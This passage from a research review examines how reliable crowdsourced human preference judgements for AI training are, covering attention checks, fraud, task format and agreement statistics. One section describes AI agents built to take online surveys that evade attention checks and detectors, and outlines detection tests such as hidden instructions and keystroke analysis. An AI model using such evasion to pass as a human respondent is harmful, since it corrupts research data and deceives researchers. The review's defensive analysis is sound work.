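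As a check, the researchers sometimes replaced one of the two outputs with the same model's answer to a different prompt. Workers rated the misplaced output lower more than 97% of the time. Someone choosing both scores at random would rate it lower only 40% of the time, since the two scores would tie a fifth of the time. If careful workers never failed this check, at most about 5% of these judgements were made at random.

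The same workers were much less reliable on facts. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs themselves for each kind of error and compared their results with the crowd's. The crowd found too few factual errors and too few places where the output misrepresented its source text. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are imperfect, but they took more care over them than the crowd did.

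Workers missed more errors when the answers sounded confident. The researchers had given the language models hidden instructions to answer either with authority or with caution. In the cautious answers, workers reported more factual errors than in the models' normal answers, while the researchers found fewer. Across all the outputs, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't show which caused which, since a good answer may also sound more confident.

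Workers marked answers planted from other prompts as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though such answers can be true and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole answer that influences their other ratings.

Overall scores depended little on whether the facts were right. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score and found that refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations lowered it far less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to weight these errors the same way.

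These mistakes do not produce chance-level agreement, because two workers who both trust the confident reply agree with each other. They also pass the attention check, even though they choose the wrong answer. To catch this, a researcher would need different gold pairs, each with a hesitant, correct reply and a confident reply that contains an error. A reward model trained on judgments from people who make the same mistake would be poor at finding such pairs.

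### Checks in two recent studies

Large preference datasets now combine several kinds of check. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Meta collected Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling company supplied the workers and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour. They chose their favourite of four replies, which is a slightly different task from choosing between two.

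Each worker began with ten training tasks. Across the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four replies was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other three replies might be about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. The team removed anyone who failed two or more tests. It also divided workers into groups of 500 who shared a country and language, and held back each group until its members had passed at least 85% of their tests.

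A random clicker passes such a test 25% of the time. If everyone else always passes, a group can have an 85% pass rate even when a fifth of its members click at random. The rule about individuals would remove some of these random clickers, but probably not many during training, because it takes two failed tests to remove a worker. Each worker did ten training tasks, and 9.4% of tasks were tests, so a worker saw about one test on average. If the tests were placed at random, only about a quarter of workers would have seen at least two.

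The team also used written explanations to find careless workers. In training, workers had to justify every choice. Auditors graded a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations, and a group could move on only if at least 85% of its explanations were medium or high quality. During the main collection, workers explained 28% of their choices. The team removed people who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or appeared to have used AI. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 people for failing several checks.

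Both methods suit a dataset meant to record differences in taste. A recipe is a bad science essay whatever a worker's values, and auditors can accept a well-argued reason for an unpopular choice. But the checks affected who took part, because workers in every country had to write their explanations in English so that auditors could read them. Zhang and colleagues warn that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no English.

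In *PlaylistEval*, Islam and Song (2026) used Mechanical Turk shortly before it closed, and the agreement they found was very different from that in most studies on the platform. Three workers judged each of 152 pairs of answers to questions about long videos. The workers needed an approval rate of at least 95%, 1,000 accepted tasks, an address in a mainly English-speaking country and Amazon's Masters qualification. One item in ten was a trivial check, and Islam and Song planned to discard all ratings from anyone who failed. They report that workers passed all 40 checks.

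Krippendorff's alpha was 0.781, and 93.0% of individual choices matched the answer the researchers intended to win. The attention checks probably contributed little to this agreement. If the 40 passes include everyone who took part, the checks removed nobody. The researchers made the answers by adding visual errors of different severity to a correct one, so almost every item worked as a gold pair. The interface also underlined the places where the two answers differed and showed the relevant moments of video. Workers typically spent 7 to 11 minutes on each item and wrote at least 20 words to explain their choice.

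The workers' agreement is better evidence of attention than the checks. They chose the two positions almost equally often, so the square root of alpha gives a lower bound of 88% on the share of pairs they actually judged. They earned an average of $8.23 an hour, far less than the Community Alignment workers. People on Mechanical Turk could evidently agree when a comparison had an answer and they could see the evidence for it.

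### AI agents that pass the checks

All these methods assume that a person is answering. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported in 2025 that an AI agent built to take surveys evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* explains that researchers designed the usual checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding, but language models reliably follow complicated instructions. Gold pairs may be no better at detecting AI, because if a researcher chooses the pairs on which one AI model is most certain, another is likely to get them right.

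Two studies appear to give different estimates of how often agents take surveys in practice. The low estimate, at most 1% of responses outside Mechanical Turk, comes from *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study led by Prolific researcher Andrew Gordon. The same study flagged 11–16% of responses on Mechanical Turk.

The higher estimates come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people who took a survey in person, and on several commercial AI agents. Some tests caught almost no agents, and others wrongly flagged more than 16% of the real people. Five worked well, but the conventional attention check was not among them. The best test recorded typing and flagged unnaturally fast or regular keystrokes, very few keystrokes, and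 suspicious pasting. The others used instructions that only software could see, questions that required superhuman knowledge, and an automated test of browser behaviour.

The researchers counted a response as possible AI if it failed any of the five tests.

| Source | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
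| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Gordon's team used an automated check of the environment in which someone completed the survey to look for software operating by itself. The tests by Zhang and colleagues could also catch a person who pasted in text from elsewhere. The people tested in person had research assistants nearby and little chance to do that, so their 2.4% failure rate may be too low a baseline for people working alone at home. The researchers say that rule-breaking by humans could explain some of the online failures.

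The samples differed too. Gordon told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that the Prolific study used participants with high approval ratings. The Prolific study had about 400 respondents in each of its 13 samples, while the university researchers had 76 to 205 per platform. With 100 respondents, the margin of error on the 41% figure is about 10 percentage points either way.

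Both studies found by far the most suspicious responses on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, the 6.0% failure rate was not significantly different from the rate for people tested in person. The studies disagree mainly about the platforms in between, where one found almost no agents and the other found failure rates of roughly 9 to 20%.

Prolific paid for the study, built the detector and has a commercial interest in a low figure. According to Retraction Watch, two of the authors work for the company and a third used to advise it, although the academic authors said that Prolific had not paid them. Prolific also promises to refund twice the cost of any response found to come from an AI agent, as Bradley mentions in his open letter. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. The result is strong but covers only five AI systems. Westwood,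 who declined to join the study, objects that outsiders cannot verify it because Prolific has not given them access to the detector.

Zhang and colleagues all work at universities, and they published their data and materials. They also looked for agents that their tests might miss. Six agents built by experts who had not seen the tests failed every time. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. But it took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people about 8, and it cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned, so anyone running it would lose money, though prices may fall. The researchers recommend varying the tests so that designers cannot prepare for them.

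In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: a person gets help from an AI model, a person gives an agent a link to a survey, and an agent operates on a platform without human involvement. They reasonably argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second. In the third, an agent would have to maintain a believable identity and history while the platform watched for unusual behaviour. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code, much as he criticises Prolific for withholding its detector. Gordon is one of these critics, and another once advised Prolific. The journal that published Westwood's work rejected their reply.

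Neither study of platforms used pairwise preference judgements, and their most effective test needs typed text. On Mechanical Turk, the typing test alone caught 37 of the 41 failures, but it cannot check workers who only click A or B. Requiring a written reason would solve that problem, though it may tempt more people to use AI.

### Real people who get help from AI

Many crowdworkers seem to have used language models to do their work. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, reported use approaches one third in text-heavy crowd work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as saving a draft, so this figure is an upper limit on cheating by copying and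 pasting.

AI-written answers can look like those of an ideal participant, and a researcher who grades explanations on length and polish would rate them highly. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Janet Xu, who studies organisations there, heard about such answers from a colleague who had noticed survey replies with fewer typos, more words and a suspicious lack of snark.

If a worker chooses honestly and then has a chatbot write the explanation, the vote is still a human preference, although the explanation no longer proves that the worker read anything. If the worker asks the chatbot which reply is better, the vote records the chatbot's preference. The tests used by Zhang and colleagues may miss both kinds of chatbot use, since they were designed to find agents that complete the whole survey.

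Such answers could change a result. At the end of their survey, Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among responses that failed the AI tests and 1.04 among those that passed. The average was significantly higher on Mechanical Turk than among people tested in person, but not after the researchers removed the suspicious responses. AI-generated answers had apparently been counted as people's opinions about AI. Something similar could happen if AI-generated answers are counted when crowdworkers judge which AI model writes better.

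### Careless and fraudulent people

Most bad data still seems to come from people. Gordon's team found that differences in human answer quality between types of platform had an effect several times larger than that of agents or AI assistance. Platforms that recruit their own participants did best, and marketplaces that pass on participants from other companies did worst. This conclusion also suits Prolific, which recruits its own participants, but researchers without ties to Prolific have also come to blame people more than machines.

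Some of the confusion comes from the word "bot". *Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys* (2022) applies it both to malicious software and to click farms, where people fill in surveys indiscriminately for money. In another 2022 paper, Webb and Tangney reported that less than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. Justin Sulik, who co-wrote a reply, points out that they had counted unfinished questionnaires and treated failed attention checks as signs of software. People also fail these checks, especially when a survey is long, dull and badly paid. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Sulik estimates that 5 to 10% of online responses are junk, depending on the platform.

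Jaffe, Litman and colleagues investigated who was behind the worst accounts on Mechanical Turk. In studies between 2018 and 2023, they showed workers with a history of poor data pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as the eggplant, or brinjal. Of these workers, 96% gave the Indian names. The team then invited suspicious respondents to video interviews and met real people, many of whom spoke little English. It also found social networks where people shared advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale.

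The evidence that these were people is strong, but it comes from a group chosen for its bad record, so it does not show how common such workers were. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which sells access to screened participants, so he too has a commercial interest in the subject. *Data Quality in Online Crowdsourced Surveys* describes US federal indictments over similar fraud schemes that paid people to impersonate legitimate survey takers and used virtual private networks, which can hide a person's location.

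Someone who buys an established crowdworker account also gets its approval rate, number of accepted tasks and registered country, which weakens screening based on those records. A buyer with limited English may still understand the instruction "select Response 1" and pass an attention check without being able to compare two long replies.

These workers sometimes favor one answer instead of clicking at random. The Association for Psychological Science reports that the problem respondents in Litman's studies said yes more often than no, perhaps because saying yes tends to qualify people for more surveys. Kay similarly found that workers on Mechanical Turk agreed with contradictory statements. In a pairwise comparison, such workers might habitually choose the first reply.

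Junk answers at these rates can explain very low agreement on some platforms but not on others. When some answers are random clicks, kappa is proportional to the square of the share of comparisons that workers judge. If everyone who failed the AI tests clicked at random and did as many comparisons as everyone else, kappa would fall to about a third of its true value on Mechanical Turk, where 41% failed, and to 88% of it on Prolific, where 6% failed. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study came from Prolific and had a kappa of 0.08 for writing quality. If 6% of them had clicked at random, removing those readers would have raised kappa to 0.09. If 10% had, which is the top of Sulik's range, removing them would have raised it to 0.10.

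## Experiments on task difficulty, question wording and answer format

Random clicks and AI agents probably explain only a little of the low agreement on Prolific. The rest has to come from the outputs, the questions or real differences between the people judging. Researchers can test how much the task matters by changing it while recruiting the same kind of worker.

### Guessing whether a person or GPT-3 wrote a text

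In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) varied which language model wrote the texts. Each of 780 Mechanical Turk workers read five texts, some by people and some by a machine, and marked each one as definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine or definitely machine. The machine texts came from GPT-2 for half the workers and from GPT-3, its 2020 successor, for the other half. The texts were stories, local news articles or recipes, which the researchers cut off soon after the hundredth word. Workers judged one text at a time, and every answer was either right or wrong, so differences in taste can't explain the errors.

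The workers needed an approval rate above 95%, more than 1,000 accepted tasks and an address in the United States. They also had to say why a text seemed human or what would make it seem more human. The researchers excluded people whose comments were copied, vague or inconsistent with their answers, which removed 445 people (18.6%) across this experiment and a follow-up. The 780 workers who remained in this experiment made 3,900 judgements.

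| Result | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, all texts | 57.9% | 49.9% |
| Correct guesses, stories | 62% | 48% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, by type of text | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Answers marked "definitely" | 50–52% | 48–52% |

Workers did no better than chance at telling GPT-3's texts from human-written ones, yet they were as confident as the workers who judged GPT-2's texts. They labeled GPT-3's stories as human about 64% of the time, slightly more often than stories written by people.

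Carelessness probably doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, because the researchers recruited, screened and paid both groups in the same way. Workers who skip some texts will score closer to 50%, but they lose their whole advantage only if they skip every text. The comments also suggest that workers were reading. In a sample of 150 comments on the GPT-3 task, nearly twice as many were about form, such as spelling and style, as about meaning. Workers cited the same features for opposite answers. For example, some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine, which helps explain why alpha was close to zero.

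The experiment can't show how well a careful reader would have done, because workers may have answered some questions without judging the text. To reach 57.9% on GPT-2, they must have judged at least 16% of the texts, even if they got all of those right and answered the rest at random. The GPT-3 group gave 1,950 answers, so its true accuracy was probably no higher than about 52%. Careful readers would then have been right at most about 53% of the time if that group judged 80% of its texts, but could have been right up to 63% of the time if it judged only 16%.

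Clark and colleagues then recruited 1,170 new workers for the GPT-3 task and gave each of them one of three short trainings. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after three practice texts with explained answers, and 53% after three practice pairs. Only the practice texts produced a significant gain overall, and that gain was not significant for any single type of text. The share of comments about meaning also rose from 25% to 50% with the practice texts, so workers evidently paid attention. But "definitely" answers rose by 14 percentage points, while accuracy rose by only five.

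Agreement stayed low after training, with alpha never above 0.11. The group that reached 0.11 was right 50% of the time, so what its members agreed on did not help them answer correctly. The researchers also tried a more demanding training in which workers rewrote the machine text, but abandoned it after fewer than 30% of the workers stayed with it.

These results apply only partly to pairwise preference judgements. Workers who cannot tell which of two texts a machine wrote may still agree that one is clearer. But the same habit of judging by spelling and style could make them miss differences in content when both outputs are fluent.

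### Pairwise comparisons near chance

Pairwise studies have found agreement almost as low. Two of the clearest cases gave workers three or four answers to choose from instead of a five- or seven-point scale, so disagreement about how strongly they preferred an output did not lower the agreement.

*Re3* (2022) describes a system that plans, drafts and revises long stories. Mechanical Turk workers compared its stories with stories from simpler systems and from versions of the system with parts removed. They said which story they preferred or found more interesting, which had the more coherent plot and which stayed closer to the premise. For each question they could choose story A, story B, "both are about equally good" or "neither is good". The researchers told workers they would check responses by hand. The 15 kappas for these questions ranged from −0.03 to 0.20, and 13 were below 0.10.

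The researchers blamed subjective questions and their own instructions, which told workers to read quickly or skim. They paid $1.50 for a task they expected to take five minutes, a rate of $18 an hour. Each story was about 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2,300 words, so a fast reader would have needed 15 minutes to read both. Workers who did so would have earned less than $6 an hour.

Workers skimming the stories fits the results better than differences in taste. Agreement was about as low on which story stayed closer to the premise (average kappa 0.08) as on which was more interesting (0.07), though taste should affect the second question more. Many of the pairs also differed clearly. In sample stories the researchers examined, the two simpler systems often strayed from the premise while Re3 followed it, yet kappa on that question was only 0.05 for one of those systems and 0.09 for the other. The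 answer options may have lowered agreement further, since two people who saw no difference would disagree if one chose "both" and the other "neither".

*DOC* (2022), which presents a later system, reports higher kappas, from 0.15 to 0.42. On all three questions, annotators agreed least when comparing that system with Re3 and more when comparing it with a simpler system. We would expect this if agreement falls as outputs become closer in quality.

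In the search-answer study by Gienapp and colleagues, where most questions allowed A, B or neutral, even members of the research team barely agreed on pairs that had divided the crowd. They had good reason to read closely, so the disagreement is better explained by pairs that were hard to separate than it is in *Re3*. But only three people judged 30 pairs, which is too small a sample to rule out moderate agreement.

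*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) describes a pilot in which the researchers chose the comparison they expected to be closest. Three annotators compared 20 pairs of story continuations from two versions of the same model. Kappa was 0.18 for plot and lower for language. The researchers call this fair agreement for a difficult comparison. But if both answers were equally popular, random clicking would produce kappas with a standard error of 0.13, so 0.18 could easily be due to chance. It is also compatible with a true kappa of 0.4.

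Workers on the same platforms can agree well above chance. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), 428 Prolific workers compared pairs of user interfaces made by different methods, choosing one or calling a tie. Kappa was 0.525, even though the approval threshold was 90%, lower than the 99% in the search-answer study. This isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that what workers compare can affect agreement more than a small difference in the approval threshold. Islam and Song found high agreement even on Mechanical Turk, using an interface that underlined the differences between two answers.

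### Close, long and difficult outputs

Agreement also tends to fall as outputs get better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), trained Korean annotators scored single answers from 1 to 5. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time, agreeing most on the worst answers and least on the best. *RLCD* (2023) compared people's pairwise choices with those of GPT-4. Apart from one test on which GPT-4 often declined to judge, people and GPT-4 agreed least when both systems were strong.

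Even professional translators can disagree about which of two translations is better when the two are close in quality. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators compare systems of similar estimated quality on a five-point scale, from one translation being much better to the other being much better. Alpha was only 0.24, calculated on whether they favoured one translation, the other or neither. A lack of training or language skill is a poor explanation for this low agreement, because these translators regularly evaluate translations.

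When the translators saw two translations side by side, they agreed most on the shortest passages. Mechanical Turk workers who rated single stories in *The Next Chapter* (2023) similarly agreed most on five-sentence stories and least on those with more than 20 sentences. But the long and short stories came from different datasets, so their subject or style may have mattered too. A cleaner test would show the same outputs at several lengths.

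Even outputs that differ greatly in quality can be hard to compare. *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?* (Saha, Hase and colleagues, 2022) ranked short reasoning puzzles by how confidently a language model learned the right answers. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test on similar puzzles then compared explanations of the answers written by people with those written by GPT-3. Agreement (alpha) was lower for hard puzzles on all three questions, falling from 0.63 to 0.61 for grammar, from 0.51 to 0.43 for how well the explanation supported the answer, and from 0.45 to 0.37 for how widely it applied.

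Workers agreed slightly less on the hard puzzles, even though GPT-3's explanations were much worse than people's on those puzzles and nearly as good on the easy ones. If agreement depended only on this gap in quality, it should have been higher on the hard puzzles. Workers may have found it harder to tell whether either explanation was right.

### Changing the question

Sometimes workers disagree because of the question rather than the outputs. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) asked 18 Mechanical Turk workers to score 40 chatbot and human replies to Twitter conversations, one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Kappa was 0.12 when the question was how specific a reply was to its context. It rose to 0.31 in a new survey of the same size, in which the researchers asked how common the reply was and gave a better description and more intuitive examples.

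The researchers had suspected that "specificity" was too hard to understand in a survey, and the result supports this. They changed both the word and the examples, so the result can't show whether the new word or the better examples raised agreement. The new question also measures something slightly different, since a reply can be unusual without being specific to the conversation. Agreement therefore rose partly because the question was about something simpler.

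Agreement was higher still, with a kappa of 0.63, when workers gave a single overall score. It rose slightly more when they gave that score on a separate page before seeing the other questions. The researchers therefore dropped the detailed questions from their main survey. That makes the data cleaner but leaves out the reasons for a score, and workers can give the same overall score even if they disagree about what makes a reply specific.

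Some questions are easier because workers can check the answer on the page. In the search-answer study, alpha was 0.28 both when workers were asked which response covered more aspects of the topic and when they were asked which explained more. It was 0.11 when they were asked which had the more consistent style. But workers asked about coverage may also be drawn to the longer answer.

### Ratings compared with direct choices

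Developers often prefer pairwise judgements because people differ in how generously they use a rating scale. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) gives an extreme example. Three people rated outputs from eight systems on 290 items, and their average scores were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Each pair of raters' scores had a correlation of 0.17 or 0.18, but alpha was 0.014, because differences in generosity lower alpha but do not affect correlation.

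Direct comparisons would remove the effect of a rater's general generosity, but not all of the disagreement in that study. The three raters also differed consistently over which systems were better, by far more than random variation would produce. Part of this could be because the generous rater had little room left at the top of the scale to score better systems higher. The rest seems to come from differences in taste or in how each person understood the task, which direct comparisons would not resolve.

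*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) compared the two formats in three pairs of experiments with students and university staff, most of them studying linguistics. In each pair, one experiment asked for ratings of single texts. The other showed two texts above a slider, which people moved towards the text they preferred, and further for a stronger preference. The table gives Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people ranked the systems on a scale from 0 to 1.

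| Texts | Clarity, ratings | Clarity, preferences | Fluency, ratings | Fluency, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia introductions | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Weather forecasts | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Descriptions of furniture and faces | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Direct comparison improved agreement on clarity in all three experiments but barely changed agreement on fluency. Belz and Kow suggest that evaluators found clarity harder to rate in isolation. In the Wikipedia experiments, individual evaluators also judged clarity more consistently when they compared texts. These scores summarise rankings built from many judgements, so they are higher than kappa or alpha would be for single pairs.

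Recent experiments differ on how much comparison improves agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic quality, individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when people compared pairs and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated single items. Gienapp and colleagues found a larger gap. After they weighted workers by estimated competence, alpha averaged 0.41 for comparisons and 0.21 for separate ratings on a four-point scale.

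Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no such advantage. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data, with two students judging each pair. The students scored each reply from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, said which of the two was better and whether it was a little or much better. Kappa was 0.38 when the researchers turned the separate scores into preferences and 0.40 for the direct choices.

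The translation study also found little benefit in asking for a simple choice. The same three translators judged each text in three formats, and the researchers converted every result to a preference or a tie before calculating alpha.

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
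| Choose the better translation, without marking errors | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Marking errors side by side improved agreement most, especially for English to German. It also made translators more consistent when the same error appeared in both translations. In Chinese to English, they marked matching error spans 68% of the time, up from 27%. But side-by-side marking took about 20% longer than marking errors one translation at a time, while choosing without marking errors took about 60% less time. Comparison seems to have helped most when it made people look for specific differences.

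These studies conflict partly because they measured agreement differently. Dsouza and Kovatchev subtracted each person's score for reply A from the same person's score for reply B, and Song and colleagues compared each translator's scores in a similar way. Both methods remove the effect of how generous a rater is overall, just as direct comparison does. Gienapp and colleagues calculated alpha on the separate ratings, so generous and strict workers counted as disagreeing. But differences in generosity can't explain the gain in clarity that Belz and Kow found, because their measure used ranks. Their evaluators may have needed a second text to see what was unclear about the first.

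Dsouza and Kovatchev also argue that disagreement depends more on the format than on the pair. For each format, they listed the pairs on which two students differed by three or four points, and the two lists overlapped by only 25%. But with only two people judging each pair, chance alone would make the lists differ. Suppose half of the pairs are equally contentious in both formats, and people differ this much on a quarter of those each time. About 12.5% of all pairs would be on each list, close to the 10% and 13% they found, and the lists would overlap by 25%. Separating the two explanations would require more judgements per pair.

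The same students often changed their minds between formats. The kappa between a student's direct choices and the preferences implied by that student's scores was 0.50, not much above the 0.40 between two different students. This suggests that most of the disagreement did not come from firm differences in taste, which should have made each student much more consistent across formats.

Pairwise judgements also cost more when researchers need to compare many outputs. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) used sets of 12 search results and paid about 0.9 cents for a rating and 1.9 cents for a comparison. Twelve results form 66 pairs, so comparing every pair costs more than 11 times as much as rating each result once. Hosking and colleagues chose a compromise based on an earlier experiment, RankME, in which workers agreed best when they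 saw several outputs together but scored each one separately.

### How workers read before choosing

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what people read while they made ordinary forced choices. Three hundred Prolific workers, all native English speakers with approval rates of at least 95%, judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. The text was blurred until a worker moved the mouse over it. Each worker saw ten pairs from Anthropic's data, and three workers judged each of the 1,000 pairs. Alpha was 0.25, which means that two workers chose the same reply about 62% of the time.

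The reading records are evidence against carelessness as the main cause. The researchers excluded trials in which a worker read less than 10% of the words, but these were only 1.9% of all trials. Pairs of workers who disagreed had read almost the same share of the words (57%) as pairs who agreed (58%). These figures understate how much the workers read, because people barely pause on short words such as "a" and "the". The blurred text may have made workers more attentive than usual, as some people in a pilot reported.

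Workers reread something in 54% of trials. They went back to the reply they eventually chose in 38% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25%. Rereading was significantly more common among workers who agreed. Going back and forth between the replies, which happened in about 18% of trials, was more common among those who disagreed. They also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word compared with 315 for workers who agreed.

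de Langis and colleagues interpret rereading as careful review and going back and forth as indecision. Together these fit close calls better than random clicking, since someone who wasn't reading would have no reason to keep checking both replies. But rereading may not cause agreement. When one reply is clearly better, people may simply glance at it again before choosing it. To test whether rereading helps, researchers could require half of the workers to do it.

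The study also found that attentive workers skipped more words towards the ends of replies, especially in the reply they rejected. This saves time if a reply is already clearly worse, but workers could miss an important error in the last paragraph and confidently choose the wrong reply. If they all stop early, they may agree on that mistake.

### Ties, forced choices and scale length

A tie option lets workers report that two outputs seem equally good, while a forced choice makes them guess. Suppose two attentive workers always agree on the half of the pairs that have a clear winner and see no difference in the rest. The table shows their agreement under three arrangements, assuming that A and B win equally often.

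| Answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | Kappa with squared penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tie allowed, and both use it for every even pair | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tie allowed, but each uses it for half the even pairs | 69% | 0.52 | 0.67 |

A tie option greatly improves agreement if workers use it consistently. If two workers use it differently, their raw agreement is lower than with a forced choice, even though they see exactly the same differences between the outputs. Penalizing disagreements by their squared distance recovers part of the lost agreement.

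In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and people who called more ties agreed less with the group's ranking. The researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences. Even sincere ties make a ranking less precise, because they give no information about order. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) also attributes low agreement partly to a tendency to rank explanations as equal.

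Ties can also show that a disagreement is mild. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained staff and people hired from the general public judged 209 pairs of replies as better, the same or worse. The two groups gave the same answer 70% of the time and opposite answers 4.5% of the time. In the remaining 25.5%, one group preferred a reply and the other called the pair a tie. If both groups had been forced to choose, they would have given opposite preferences for many of those pairs.

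Counting ties as agreement instead overstates how often people agree. Dsouza and Kovatchev report that students agreed on 59% of direct choices, or 81% if a pair also counts as agreement whenever either student had no preference. The students chose A 43% of the time, B 37% and neither 20%. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time by the second measure, so 81% is only 13 points above chance.

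More scale points let workers separate a slight preference from a strong one, but their answers match exactly less often. This need not lower the agreement score if near matches earn partial credit. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a weighted kappa of 0.43 when they included the strength of direct preferences and 0.40 when they used only the direction. Belz and Kow also found that people could express strength fairly consistently, since differences between systems accounted for more of the variation with sliders than with ratings in most of their tests.

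*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows how people can be consistent on a five-point scale and still disagree about where the boundaries between points lie. Annotators rated how similar two responses were in form and in meaning. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.61 for form but only 0.33 for meaning. Yet 82% of the paired ratings for meaning were within one point of each other, compared with 52% for uniformly random ratings. When annotators saw a pair again, their ratings never changed by more than one point. Similarity is easier to define than quality, so preference ratings may be less stable than these.

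Very fine scales can be too difficult for workers to use. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), 60 Mechanical Turk workers compared AI-generated images by estimating the probability that someone would prefer image X to image Y, and the probability of the reverse. The two estimates should add up to about 100%. All the workers had approval rates above 98%, but only 29 passed a filter for understanding probability. The others were more willing to say that X was likely to win than that Y was likely to lose, although the two statements mean the same thing. Even before the filter, the average estimates favoured the expected images, so simply asking workers to choose between X and Y might have identified the winner.

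## How reliable the preference data used for training is

Several AI developers published agreement rates for their own preference data between 2019 and 2023. Their annotators agreed far more often than the general readers who compared literary excerpts, but two of them still gave opposite answers on roughly a quarter to a third of pairs.

### The figures that developers published

Agreement was low in an early OpenAI study, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), in which freelancers chose the best of several texts. A freelancer and an author of the paper agreed 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts. Chance agreement is below 50% when there are more than two options, so these rates are better than the same rates would be for pairs.

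Stiennon and colleagues then changed how OpenAI worked with its labellers (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). They paid by the hour and trained everyone on a shared set of comparisons, sometimes showing them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the weakest. Labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

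Three larger projects followed. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine replies at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recruited workers through Mechanical Turk and Upwork for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues at Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, in which annotators chose one of two replies and rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better/unsure".

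| Data | Annotators | Answer format | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Trained freelancers and vendor staff | Nine-point scale | Labellers with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | The same | Nine-point scale | Labellers with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened contractors | Ranking of 4–9 replies | Contractors with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
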